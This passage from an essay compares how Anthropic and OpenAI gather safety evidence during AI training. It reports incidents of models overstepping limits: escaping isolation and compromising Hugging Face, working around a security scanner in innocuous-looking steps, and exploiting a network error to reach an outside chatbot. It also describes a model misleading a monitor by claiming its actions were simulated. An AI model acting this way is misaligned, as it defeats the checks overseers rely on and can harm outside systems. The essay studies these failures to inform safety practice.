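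A score difference within normal variation is not evidence that two versions are equally safe. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2*s*. A training change would have to shift the score by about 2.8*s* for the expected difference to reach two of these larger standard deviations, so a smaller but still important effect could easily go unnoticed.

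Anthropic later tested the effect of alignment environments more directly. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of these environments. The resulting model's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model in the same experiment. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the early environments was a mistake.

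An assessor could have learned from a training record that the two versions differed in this way, but not which was safer, because Anthropic had little evidence at the time that the environments helped and weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The later experiment made this part of the record more useful by giving assessors some reason to prefer a model whose training included such environments.

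### Searching for warning signs

The Opus 4.6 incident is relevant to Anthropic's argument from earlier models. It happened in January 2026, before the April report, but Anthropic did not find it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a group of exercises with internet access. After finding the incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

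The incident shows that a record can look clean because nobody has searched it thoroughly. It does not contradict the April claim, which concerned coherent misaligned goals and warning signs after release. The incident took place in testing, and the model tried eight times to give up the exercise.

A monitor may misinterpret signs of bad behaviour even when it reviews the right transcript. Anthropic tested whether its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught Mythos 5's behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when researchers removed the reasoning. The model's claims that everything was simulated had misled the monitor. The test did not involve the training monitor in the April report, but any argument from detectable signs has the same weakness.

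Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the AI auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The company believes that repairing faulty environments and adding alignment training contributed to the improvement, but it cannot fully explain why Mythos 5 was so prone to biased reasoning.

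### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

OpenAI has begun to base some training decisions on this kind of evidence. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped its isolation during a security evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. This precaution is sensible, but it relies on the repeatability premise, and the large run may produce behaviour that the smaller ones did not.

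On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, made while the developer can still stop training. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

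In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes them in detail. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

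| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Alignment, automatic classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Alignment, automatic classifiers and investigation after the event |

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Evidence about alignment matters more once staff start using the model, which can then reach the internet, company messages and source code. Before staff start using it, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real coding work.

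These OpenAI documents explain which checks a model must pass, but they tell outsiders less than Anthropic's report does about how the company weighs the evidence on a particular model. Anthropic lists the evidence in support of one model's training and states a verdict, which readers can dispute. The advantage of OpenAI's approach is that weak evidence can stop a model from moving to the next stage.

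Both companies have also learned about important failures from internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model that had deliberately worked around a security scanner in a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The company paused internal use of the model, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and built new evaluations from the incidents.

When a developer relies on isolation, part of its safety argument rests on conventional software and networks, where engineers can usually trace a failure to a particular mistake. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models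 until 1 October, investigated the cause, and blocked such connections at two independent layers.
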